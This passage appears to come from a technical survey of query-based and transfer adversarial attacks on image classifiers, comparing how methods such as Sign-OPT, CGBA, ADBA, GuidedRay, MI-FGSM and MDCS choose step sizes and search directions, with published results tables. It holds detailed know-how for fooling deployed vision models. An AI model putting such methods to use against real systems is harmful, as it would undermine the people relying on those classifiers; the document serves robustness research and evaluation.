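Opt, which Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced, turns yes-or-no answers into a number that an ordinary optimiser can reduce. For a direction v from the original image x, it defines

$$h(v)=\min\left\{\lambda>0:\ x+\lambda\frac{v}{\|v\|}\ \text{is misclassified}\right\}$$

The attack measures h, the distance to the boundary along a direction v, by moving outwards or inwards by 1% at a time until it has points on both sides of the boundary, then narrowing the gap by binary search. It does this for the current direction and for 20 slightly altered ones, estimates the gradient of h from the differences, and updates v.

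Cheng and colleagues set the update step by a backtracking line search instead of using the fixed step in their theory. They say this takes extra queries but makes the attack more stable and avoids hand-tuning, though they give no results for a fixed step. Since h is a number, the search can check whether a step has brought the boundary closer, which HopSkipJump's halving test can't do.

The drawback is that measuring h takes many queries. The probing radius is 0.005, so an error of 0.001 in each of two distances can change the estimated slope by 0.4. Each distance therefore needs an accurate search, and estimating one gradient takes hundreds of queries.

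With large query budgets, Opt did better than the Boundary Attack in Cheng and colleagues' untargeted tests. On CIFAR-10, it reached an average distance of 0.145 with about 134,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 0.150 with about 220,000. It did not outperform the Boundary Attack at 20,000 queries in the HopSkipJump comparison. Opt also works on decision trees, because h can vary smoothly even when the model's output doesn't. On a two-class physics task, it reached an average distance of 0.17 with about 30,000 queries.

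*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) kept this formulation and the same line search but estimated the gradient with far fewer queries. To compare a new direction with the current one, it queries a single point along the new direction at the current distance h(v). If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise it is further away. The attack adds up 200 random directions, each multiplied by its resulting sign, and only then runs the line search and measures the new distance.

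The table shows the ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks. The paper's table calls them averages, but they appear to be medians.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 | ImageNet, 30,000 | ImageNet, 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3.12 | 0.78 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| Opt | 0.77 | 0.33 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

Opt and Sign-OPT search for the step in the same way, so Sign-OPT's improvement comes from needing fewer queries to estimate each direction. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change to the image.

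Sign-OPT's convergence theorem gives little help in choosing a step size. For T iterations with Q directions each, it bounds the average gradient length by a multiple of √d/√T + d/√Q. The second term doesn't shrink as T grows, and for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) with Q = 200 it is 217.

### Searching along a semicircle

The curvature-aware geometric black-box attack (CGBA), from 2023, replaces the straight step with a curve. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests it. CGBA estimates a direction at the boundary, much as HopSkipJump does. It then draws a semicircle that bends towards this direction and whose diameter, of length D, is the line from the original image to the current one. A point at an angle ψ from that line, measured at the original, lies at distance D cos ψ from the original, so every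 other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current image is.

Khine and colleagues' version tries points on the semicircle at angles of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on. The first three are at 71%, 38% and 20% of the current distance from the original image. The search stops increasing the angle when the model returns the original class, which must happen eventually because the semicircle ends at the original image. It then locates the boundary by bisecting the angle between that point and the current image.

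If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the closest point that the estimated direction allows. In the earlier example, the distance to that point is 3.83, the same as with the best straight step. The attacker doesn't need to choose a first trial length to find it.

Khine and colleagues moved this search from pixels into the compressed code of an autoencoder. Their attack, LGC, encodes the original image and searches for a nearby code along a semicircle. It decodes both codes and adds the difference between the two decoded images to the original image, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors largely cancel out. A variant, LGC-H, starts with half the angle between the current line and the estimated direction. It halves this angle until the model misclassifies the image, then searches along a straight line to the original.

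The table gives average ℓ2 distances on ImageNet after 10,000 queries, over 200 images or image pairs per network.

| Task | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | CGBA | LGC | LGC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 4.66 | 4.72 | 9.45 | 2.38 | 3.44 |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 2.55 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 3.08 | 2.58 |
| ViT, untargeted | 4.61 | 4.30 | 1.71 | 3.10 | 3.32 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 21.6 | 69.6 | 77.9 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
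| ViT, targeted | 10.7 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

CGBA did best by far on the untargeted ViT task and worst on both ResNet-50 tasks, so a curved search is not reliably better than a straight one. On VGG-16, its median of 1.41 was the lowest, but a minority of difficult images raised its average. Khine and colleagues ran CGBA with the same probing radius and initial number of probes as LGC, and those settings may not suit a search in pixel space.

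In untargeted attacks, LGC's advantage was largest with few queries. After 1,000 queries on the ResNet-50 task, its average distance was 7.3, compared with 23.0 for CGBA and 29.0 for HopSkipJump. With more queries, the pixel attacks sometimes did better than LGC. In targeted attacks, LGC improved relative to the others as the number of queries grew. On ResNet-50, its average distance was slightly larger than HopSkipJump's after 1,000 queries (65.9 against 61.9) but much smaller after 10,000.

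On the untargeted ViT task, LGC's distance after 10,000 queries was 81% larger than CGBA's, though Khine and colleagues call the deficit marginal. They put more weight on visual quality, where LGC did better, with a structural similarity score of 0.996 compared with 0.993 for CGBA (1 means identical).

They attribute part of the gain to a larger search space, with up to 2k dimensions for a code of length k. That figure is only an upper limit, and their theorem lets both codes vary. The attack fixes the original image's code, so the possible changes still have at most k dimensions. The improvement more plausibly comes from keeping the photograph itself as the starting point.

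LGC and LGC-H estimate directions in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of the search better than most comparisons between attacks do. Khine and colleagues designed LGC-H for targeted attacks, where the target class's region is often narrow, but LGC reached smaller average distances in every targeted test on undefended ImageNet networks with the default autoencoder. With another autoencoder, the averages on the targeted ViT task were almost equal after 10,000 queries, at 10.9 for LGC and 10.7 for LGC-H. In pixel space, the corresponding angle-halving version of CGBA did better than plain CGBA on the targeted ResNet-50 task, with 50.4 against 77.9. Which search works better seems to depend on the space it runs in.

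### Comparing directions without finding the boundary

Measuring the exact distance to the decision boundary along two directions wastes queries if the attacker only wants to know which direction is better. RayS, a 2020 attack with an ℓ∞ budget, changes every pixel value by the same amount r, up or down. It flips the signs of these changes in one block of values at a time, using smaller blocks as the attack proceeds, and measures the distance to the boundary along each promising new direction. Each measurement takes about 10 queries for an accuracy of 0.001.

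*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) replaced the measurement with a comparison. It makes two new directions by flipping two different blocks, and tests both at the smallest r that has worked so far. If neither causes a misclassification, ADBA keeps the old direction. If just one does, ADBA keeps that direction and that r. If both do, ADBA adjusts r until only one does, then keeps that direction and the new r.

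Suppose that the boundary lies within r along either direction with probability a, independently. The chance that one trial separates the two directions is

$$P=2a(1-a)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1/2 at a = 1/2, so the best r is the median of the possible boundary distances. A comparison then takes an average of four queries, from two trials of two queries each. Basic ADBA uses the midpoint of the remaining range, while the variant ADBA-md estimates the median from a distribution fitted in advance.

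ADBA-md and basic ADBA differ only in how they choose r. In tests on six ImageNet networks, ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for basic ADBA. ADBA-md needed up to 18% more iterations because each one reduced r by less, but it still used 6% to 20% fewer queries overall.

ADBA-md used 35% to 58% fewer queries on average than RayS. On ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% of images with an average of 686 queries, while RayS succeeded on 98.8% with an average of 1,244.

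HopSkipJump has a success rate of only 12.7% in the same test. But in Chen and colleagues' ℓ∞ test on an ImageNet ResNet, its median distance was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images were well within 0.05. Perhaps Wang and colleagues ran the ℓ2 version, which isn't designed to limit the largest change to any pixel. Their comparison with RayS is more reliable evidence, since both attacks search the same kind of direction under the same budget.

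### Finding a first direction

RayS and ADBA start by increasing every pixel value. In an untargeted attack this usually reaches some wrong class, but in a targeted attack it may never reach the wanted one. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) start instead from a photograph of the target class. They rotate it, crop it, change its colours or add noise, and record whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the original. These signs form a candidate direction.

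GuidedRay tests each candidate direction with one query, at a point whose ℓ2 distance from the original equals that of the altered photograph. If the model returns the target class, the attack accepts the direction, finds the boundary along it by binary search and continues with RayS's block flips. Otherwise it moves on to another candidate, even though the direction might have worked at a different distance.

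The table gives success rates for targeted attacks. The budgets were 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, where each pixel value could change by up to 51 levels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
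| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

Two ablations suggest that most of the gain over RayS comes from finding a good first direction. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the systematic block flips with random ones, the attack still succeeded on 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images within 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, giving RayS a single starting direction from a target-class photograph helped only slightly. Testing many varied candidates helped more. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when it had 30 target-class photographs to draw on instead of one.

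The paper's single-query test reportedly accepted 47.2% of directions taken from unaltered target-class photographs on ImageNet. But when Yuan and colleagues tried 200 lengths along directions of the same kind, only 10.1% ever reached the target class. The 47.2% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, because trying one length shouldn't succeed more often than trying 200, unless the two experiments handled out-of-range pixel values differently.

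In untargeted attacks, where a first direction is easy to find, GuidedRay had a small advantage over RayS on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 0.03 and 1,000 queries, each succeeded on 67.6% of ImageNet images.

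## Experiments with step sizes on substitute models

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs an iterative attack on a substitute model and sends only the finished image to the target. The substitute's gradients are exact, so the attack doesn't need the short steps that noisy estimates require. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) gives the standard form, which is PGD with the substitute's loss L_s in place of the target's. Because the update doesn't depend on the target, a step size that raises L_s as fast as possible can produce an image that fools only the substitute.

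### Overfitting to the substitute

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They attacked ImageNet networks using 1,000 images that every network classified correctly, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16 levels. FGSM took one step of 16 levels, while I-FGSM, the iterative version introduced by Kurakin and colleagues, took ten steps of 1.6. The table gives success rates with Inception v3 as the substitute.

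| Attack | Inception v3 (substitute) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM (with momentum) | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

I-FGSM fooled the substitute every time but transferred less often than single-step FGSM. Across four substitutes, FGSM transferred better in 10 of the 12 pairings with other normally trained networks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the attack exploits quirks of the substitute's decision boundary that other networks don't share. Zhou and Hou draw the same conclusion in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*.

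I-FGSM transfers less well to other models as the number of iterations grows. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attacked Inception v3 using ResNet-50 as the substitute model. I-FGSM succeeded on 37.1% of images with 2 iterations and on only 15.5% with 20.

Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because these attacks set the step size to η = ε/T, where T is the number of iterations. A pixel value then changes by the full ε only if all T steps have the same sign. With ε = 16 and T = 10, a value that moves one way in seven steps and the other way in three ends 6.4 levels from the original, whereas FGSM moves every value by 16 unless the valid pixel range prevents it. Splitting ε into more steps therefore tends to make the final change smaller, and smaller changes transfer less often.

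An experiment with several substitutes suggests that overfitting does matter. Dong and colleagues attacked the average of three networks' raw class scores, which makes the images depend less on the peculiarities of any one network, and tested the images on a fourth. They used each of the four networks as the target in turn. I-FGSM now had a higher success rate than FGSM on all four, for example 72.1% against 45.7% on Inception v3, although its steps were still 1.6 levels long.

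Adapting the step size to the substitute's loss doesn't solve the problem of poor transfer to other models. APGD, an automatic version of PGD, sets its step size according to how well the attack is progressing. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports results for APGD on a ResNet-34 substitute with a perturbation budget of 8 levels. The attack fooled the substitute on 99.6% of images and Inception v3 on 20.8%. I-FGSM, with a fixed step size, fooled them on 99.6% and 20.6%, respectively.

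### Why a fixed sign step oscillates

Suppose the substitute's loss is highest when one pixel value is 5 levels above its original, and the attack takes sign steps of 2 levels. The change to that value goes 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 and so on, because each step is towards 5 but is always 2 levels long, however small the gradient becomes.

Once the value has crossed the optimum, it alternates between two points that are η apart. The farther point is at least η/2 from the optimum and can be almost η away. The attack can't settle closer, and the result depends on whether it stops after an odd or even number of steps. With steps of 2/√t, the swings shrink, and the change after ten steps is about 5.4. A step proportional to the gradient would also shrink near the optimum.

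Tao, Dai and colleagues describe the problem by rewriting the sign step as a gradient step. If g_i is the gradient's i-th component, then

$$\eta\,\text{sign}(g_i)=\frac{\eta}{|g_i|}\,g_i$$

The multiplier η/|g_i| grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero, but convergence proofs usually require it to stay bounded or shrink. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) had already interpreted FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM as gradient methods that set their steps from current gradient information alone.

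Only values whose optimum lies inside the budget keep oscillating, because projection stops the others at the edge. For example, if the optimum is 20 levels above the original and the budget is 16, the value rises by 16 levels and clipping holds it there, whatever the step size. If η is at least 2ε, every step sends each value to one edge or the other, so the final image depends only on the signs of the last gradient.

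With a step size of η = ε/T, an attack that starts at the original image never needs clipping to stay within the budget. Longer steps require clipping, but they let a pixel value recover from early steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge of the budget. In the torchattacks library, MI-FGSM defaults to a budget of 8 levels and ten steps of 2 levels each, which is 2.5 times ε/T. Results obtained with the library's default are therefore not directly comparable to those obtained with the published rule.

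### What momentum changes

MI-FGSM replaces the current gradient with a running sum:

$$m_{t+1}=\beta m_t+\frac{\nabla_x L_s(x^t)}{\|\nabla_x L_s(x^t)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t+\eta\,\text{sign}(m_{t+1})\right)$$

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its components' absolute values, puts gradients from different iterations on the same scale. The decay factor β sets how much of the old sum remains. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked near 1, the value at which the attack adds up all the normalised gradients.

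With ten iterations, momentum at least doubled I-FGSM's success rate on all three targets in the table above. MI-FGSM's success rate also stayed high as the number of iterations rose to ten, unlike I-FGSM's. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition using several substitute models.

Momentum doesn't stop the oscillation, however. In the one-value example with β = 1, the change goes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, because the accumulated sum keeps increasing it after the gradient has reversed. The swings are wider than without momentum.

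Dong and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They suggest that this helps the attack escape regions where only the substitute model is wrong. They also mention that steadier directions make the final change to the input larger, which could itself improve transfer. Their tests don't separate the two explanations.

### Adaptive steps with a regret bound

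Long, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the sign with a step that depends on past gradients. Their method is called AdaMSI-FGM. With g_t for the gradient of L_s at iteration t, the update for each value i is

$$x^{t+1}_i=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t_i+\eta_t\frac{g_{t,i}}{r_{t,i}+\xi_t}+\beta_t(x^t_i-x^{t-1}_i)\right),\qquad r_{t,i}=\sqrt{\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}g_{j,i}^2}$$

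The divisor r is the root-mean-square size of that component's gradients so far, and ξ_t is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is 4 at the first iteration and 1 at the second, r falls only from 4 to 2.9, so the second gradient moves the component by 0.34η. A sign step would move it by η both times.

The momentum factor also adapts:

$$\beta_t=\frac{s_{t-1}}{s_t+1},\qquad s_t=\lambda^{t/2}\|g_t\|_1$$

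The theorem bounds regret, which is the total, over all iterations, of how far the loss falls short of the highest loss possible within the budget. If L_s is concave and the step size η_t is proportional to 1/((s_t + 1)√t), regret over T iterations grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per iteration shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

Concavity is a poor assumption here. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the raw class scores, and in many image networks those scores are piecewise linear in the pixels. The loss is therefore convex within each linear piece, so it can be concave there only if it is a straight line in every direction.

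The bound is also very loose over ten iterations. Let G₁ be the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient within the budget. With the published setting λ = 0.6, one term of the bound is at least 6.25εG₁³. For a concave loss, the regret of any ten images within the budget is at most 20εG₁, so the bound is uninformative once G₁ exceeds 1.8. With pixels on a scale of 0 to 1, raising the loss by 1 within the experiments' budget of 4 levels requires G₁ to be at least 64, far above this threshold.

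The experiments by Long and colleagues also keep η_t constant at 0.1 levels, whereas the theorem relies on a shrinking η_t. When the gradient's norm is large and steady, β_t is about 1/√0.6, or 1.29, so each move carries over more than the whole of the previous one. If a value's gradient stays the same, each move is longer than the last, and the value reaches the edge of the budget in seven iterations.

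Long and colleagues used eight ImageNet networks as both substitutes and targets, with 500 random images. AdaMSI-FGM had a higher success rate than PGD and AutoAttack, a standard suite of white-box and score-based attacks, on all 56 pairs of different networks, by 3 to 17 percentage points. With ResNet-34 as the substitute and VGG-11 as the target, for example, the success rates were 62.4% for AdaMSI-FGM, 46.6% for PGD and 48.4% for AutoAttack. They don't report removing images that the targets already misclassified, so part of each rate may be ordinary error.

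PGD has no momentum, so MI-FGSM is a better baseline for judging the step rule. The next table shows the published success rates, averaged over three normally trained target models and three trained on adversarial examples.

| Substitute | Normal targets: MI-FGSM | AdaMSI-FGM | Adversarially trained targets: MI-FGSM | AdaMSI-FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 43.0% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
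| Inception v4 | 47.1% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 15.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 51.3% | 46.6% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 52.9% | 51.9% | 19.2% | 22.0% |

AdaMSI-FGM did better on every adversarially trained target, but on normal targets it was better in six comparisons, worse in five and tied in one. It was also slightly worse at fooling the substitutes. Replacing the sign function has at most a modest effect here, and that effect could come from the new momentum factor instead.

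AdaMI, which Tao, Long and colleagues proposed in 2025, stays closer to MI-FGSM. It divides the accumulated gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares. With a ResNet-34 substitute and a budget of 8 levels, this raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 36.8% to 38.4% and on the transformer Swin-T from about 26% to 28%. Momentum had raised the Inception v3 rate from 20.6% to 36.8%, a gain ten times as large. Tao, Long and colleagues also note that MI-FGSM may do better than AdaMI with few iterations, because its steps are longer.

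### Multipliers that can only shrink

The 2026 method of Tao, Dai and colleagues goes further and prevents each value's multiplier from ever increasing. They call it MDCS, for monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes. Applied to MI-FGSM, it computes m as before, with a decay factor that falls very slowly, and then

$$d_{t,i}=\min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\,d_{t-1,i}\right),\qquad x^{t+1}_i=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t_i+\eta_t\,d_{t,i}\,m_{t+1,i}\right)$$

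with d starting at 1. Suppose one value's accumulated gradient is 2, 4, 1 and −1 over four iterations. Sign steps would move it by η, η, η and −η. Under MDCS, the multiplier d is 1/2 and then 1/4 from the second iteration on, so the moves are η, η, η/4 and −η/4. While the accumulated gradient is above 1 and keeps growing, the two methods move the value by the same amount. MDCS shortens the moves when the accumulated gradient weakens, as it does before a reversal.

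The printed algorithm scales the gradient down too far. Dividing a gradient with more than 150,000 components by its ℓ1 norm leaves a typical component below 0.00001. Because d is at most 1, a typical value would move by less than a thousandth of a pixel level per step. MI-FGSM doesn't have this problem, because the sign doesn't depend on scale. The experiments presumably divided by the average absolute value instead, which would put typical components near 1.

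The theorem again assumes a concave loss and sets η_t = γ/√t, where γ is a constant. If x* is the best image within the budget and x̄_T is the average of the images over T iterations, it proves that

$$L_s(x^*)-L_s(\bar x_T)\le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

Running a hundred times as many iterations reduces the bound tenfold. Tao, Dai and colleagues justify concavity by noting that a successful attack raises the loss, but a convex or straight-line loss can rise too. The attack also outputs its last image instead of the average. In the image-classification experiments, η_t is constant at γε/T, with γ between 2 and 4, and only the multiplier d shrinks.

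Those experiments used 1,000 images, ten iterations and a budget of 16 levels. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the substitute. MEF and OPS are stronger recent attacks. MEF looks for images whose neighbours also have a high loss, and OPS averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 | PiT-B | Visformer-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
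| I-FGSM | 36.3% | 18.5% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 59.4% | 36.3% | 12.5% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| MI-FGSM with MDCS | 67.2% | 41.3% | 13.4% | 23.3% | 30.8% |
| MEF | 94.9% | 91.2% | 65.3% | 81.1% | 88.2% |
| MEF with MDCS | 96.4% | 93.4% | 58.7% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| OPS | 98.0% | 98.2% | 88.8% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| OPS with MDCS | 98.9% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 97.9% |

MDCS improved most results but reduced MEF's success on two of the three transformer-based targets. Choosing a better attack raised success rates far more than changing an attack's steps. On Inception v3, replacing MI-FGSM with OPS raised the success rate by 62 percentage points, while adding MDCS to MI-FGSM raised it by 5. A defender who tested Inception v3 only with I-FGSM would see 18.5% of attacks succeed, although a stronger attack using the same substitute model succeeds on almost every image.

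All these attacks fooled the ResNet-50 substitute on at least 99.3% of images, so faster convergence could hardly raise success there. The gains on the targets need another explanation. Tao, Dai and colleagues observed overfitting in the loss curves of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and found that success on the targets was more stable over the iterations with MDCS. These observations support the method but don't follow from the theorem.

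The comparison with MI-FGSM also changes both the method and the step size, because MDCS uses an η two to four times as long as the baseline's ε/T. Tests on models that match images with captions are more informative because every attack had a budget of 8 levels and a nominal step of 2. Adding MDCS to SA-AET, an attack designed for such models, raised success from 54.2% to 60.3% when the substitute was ALBEF and the target was a version of CLIP. At least in this setting, the gain doesn't come simply from a longer η.

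### Longer and growing steps

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead argued for longer steps. In *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, they multiplied the usual step by an amplification factor. When this pushes a pixel past the budget, their attack redistributes the excess to the surrounding pixels instead of just clipping it. They reasoned that different networks rely on different image regions, so a change spread over a patch is more likely to affect several networks.

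Targeted attacks may be an exception. In *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020), Gao and colleagues warn that amplified steps may underfit when the image must be classified as one particular class. They introduce a temperature parameter to improve the transfer of such attacks.

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) tested seven iterative attacks and found that larger steps helped several of the attacks that use momentum. The best step size and number of iterations varied between attacks, so no single multiple of ε/T was best for all of them.

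The case for longer steps doesn't conflict with MDCS, which limits how the multiplier changes over time but allows a large η. Tao, Dai and colleagues varied γ from 0.25 to 10, where η equals the whole budget. The success rate of MI-FGSM with MDCS on Inception v3 rose until γ was about 2, then levelled off at around 47%. Their main results give 41.3% for the same substitute and target, and they don't explain the difference. Both lines of work suggest that ε/T is too short for untargeted transfer with about ten iterations.

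Researchers disagree more about whether steps should shrink or grow during an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested four shrinking schedules on I-FGSM with a ResNet-18 substitute, scaling each so that the steps added up to ε. The schedules raised success on other networks by an average of 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points, but FGSM and I-FGSM with only a few iterations still transferred better. Under the steepest schedule, the first step used about 63% of ε, so later steps could do little to correct it.

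Zhang and colleagues then switched to increasing step sizes and updated two images in parallel. They updated the first using the sign of its current gradient, and the second using the sign of the average of all the first image's gradients so far. The second image becomes the final adversarial example. The short early steps keep the first image near the original, where Zhang and colleagues expect gradients to transfer better. For I-FGSM, this method raised the average success rate by 19.4 percentage points to 92.5%.

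Most of that gain may come from averaging the gradients, which resembles momentum with β = 1. In an ablation, the second image helped even with constant steps. Among the four growing schedules, those that rose less steeply worked better, and the logarithmic schedule worked best. This is weak evidence that increasing the step size helps, since the logarithmic schedule was also the closest to a constant step.

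*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) also increases the step size η gradually, and it replaces the sign function with tanh, a smooth function that is close to the sign for large inputs and nearly proportional to the input for small ones. In the first three iterations, many accumulated gradients were between −0.5 and 0.5, but a sign step moves those values as far as any others. With tanh, an accumulated gradient of 0.3 produces 29% of a full step and one of 2 produces 96%. MDCS also shortens the steps of values with weak accumulated gradients, but its multipliers never increase, unlike η in this method.

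## Studies that compare and tune attacks

A new attack may beat an older one for reasons that have little to do with its step rule. It may have used a substitute model, or its settings may have been carefully tuned while the older attack ran on its defaults. Studies that rerun many attacks under the same conditions indicate roughly how large these effects are, and a few experiments change only the step or search rule.

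### Unequal help and unequal time

ODS-RGF is a score-based attack that uses substitute models to choose its probing directions. The paper that introduced it reported better results than for Square Attack, but Square Attack had no substitute models in that comparison. Suya and colleagues used the same setup to test a version of Square Attack that, like ODS-RGF, had four substitute models. This version first attacks the substitutes and tries the results on the target, then runs the ordinary Square Attack only on the images for which that fails.

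| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with substitute models | 100% | 117 |

The substitute models cut Square Attack's average number of queries by 95% without changing its step schedule. This effect was far larger than the one Andriushchenko and colleagues saw when they varied the initial size of the square.

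Easy images can also hide differences between step rules. In an untargeted test on Inception v3, Square Attack's random starting pattern fooled the network on about 35% of images at the first query, before the attack had taken a step. The image of median difficulty in such a test is therefore only at about the 23rd percentile among the images that need any steps.

Suya and colleagues found that the ranking of transfer attacks can reverse when they are compared at equal computing time instead of equal iterations. They tested two variants of I-FGSM in targeted attacks on the network DenseNet-201. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 iterations, but it is almost twice as fast, so it did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

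The step size may explain part of that rise. The standard step for targeted attacks in these tests was ε/40, so 40 iterations can reach the full perturbation of ε only if every step goes in the right direction. If the longer runs kept the same step size, their extra iterations left room to make up for wrong steps, and larger steps might have brought some of the same benefit within 40 iterations.

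### Fifty-nine attacks under one protocol

*BlackboxBench* covers 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, all run with shared code. On ImageNet, the query-based attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and at most 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks or 100,000 for targeted ones. Each attack uses the settings from its original paper where possible, and reasonable values found by search otherwise. The benchmark equalises the images, networks and budgets, but some attacks may be better tuned than others.

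The researchers repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images to check whether the choice of images matters. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, although results for individual images varied widely. For query-based attacks, they attribute this variation mainly to the original image's distance from the decision boundary, since images far from it took many queries regardless of the attack.

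Small test sets give less reliable success rates. The rate over n randomly chosen images has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 5 points for 100. A test on 100 images could easily miss a step rule that raises success by 3 points, unless the rules are compared image by image.

Success rates also depend on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 1 pixel level, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. With 32 levels, NES succeeded on 79% and every other attack on 100%, so success rates at that budget can't show which step rule is better.

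CISA, which uses a substitute model, was the best label-only attack in the benchmark. The paper credits its performance to the substitute model in one place and to its "adaptive sampling and dynamic step-size adjustment strategies" in another. The benchmark tests CISA only as a whole, so the results can't show how much each contributes.

One experiment on transfer attacks isolated the effect of step size. With steps of 1 level, MI-FGSM and two related momentum attacks transferred best after 10 iterations and did worse after 50. When the researchers kept 50 iterations and changed only the step size, the attacks transferred about as well as they had after 10 iterations, or better. The researchers think that momentum accumulates too much over a long run. Resetting the momentum to zero every few iterations had a similar effect on another momentum attack, which has several step sizes.

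This is good evidence that the best step size depends on the number of iterations. However, the researchers could see how often each step size fooled the target models. An attacker who sends the target only the finished image would have to choose the step size without that information.

### A label-only attack with automatically tuned settings

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) uses automated algorithm configuration to set the parameters of DACES, a label-only attack. Configuration software replaces tuning by hand by trying combinations of settings and using the results to choose the next ones.

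DACES is based on CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidate changes from a Gaussian distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution to fit the best candidates. The step size σ sets how widely the candidates spread. DACES starts with the distribution centred on the original image, where the model usually gives every candidate the original class, and the labels don't show which candidates are better. So DACES multiplies σ by a constant factor in each generation until the model misclassifies enough candidates, then adjusts σ with the usual CMA-ES rule. Duwe and colleagues say that one misclassified candidate out of 23 is enough, but the threshold printed in their algorithm requires two.

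DACES also saves queries by not always testing all 23 candidates. At first it tests only the one closest to the original image. Once that candidate has returned to the original class, it tests about six, and when most of those have crossed the boundary, it tests all 23. This allows 80% more generations with the same number of queries.

Duwe and colleagues gave each attack 30,000 queries per image, on 200 images per network, and averaged the DACES results over ten random seeds. They measured the area under the curve of ℓ2 distance against queries. Dividing that area by 30,000 gives the average distance over the run, shown here for the better of two DACES versions and three of its rivals. The robust networks were trained on adversarial examples.

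| ImageNet network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA, angle-halving version | Evolutionary attack of Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| VGG-16 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| ViT | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Robust ResNet-101 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
| Robust VGG-16 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

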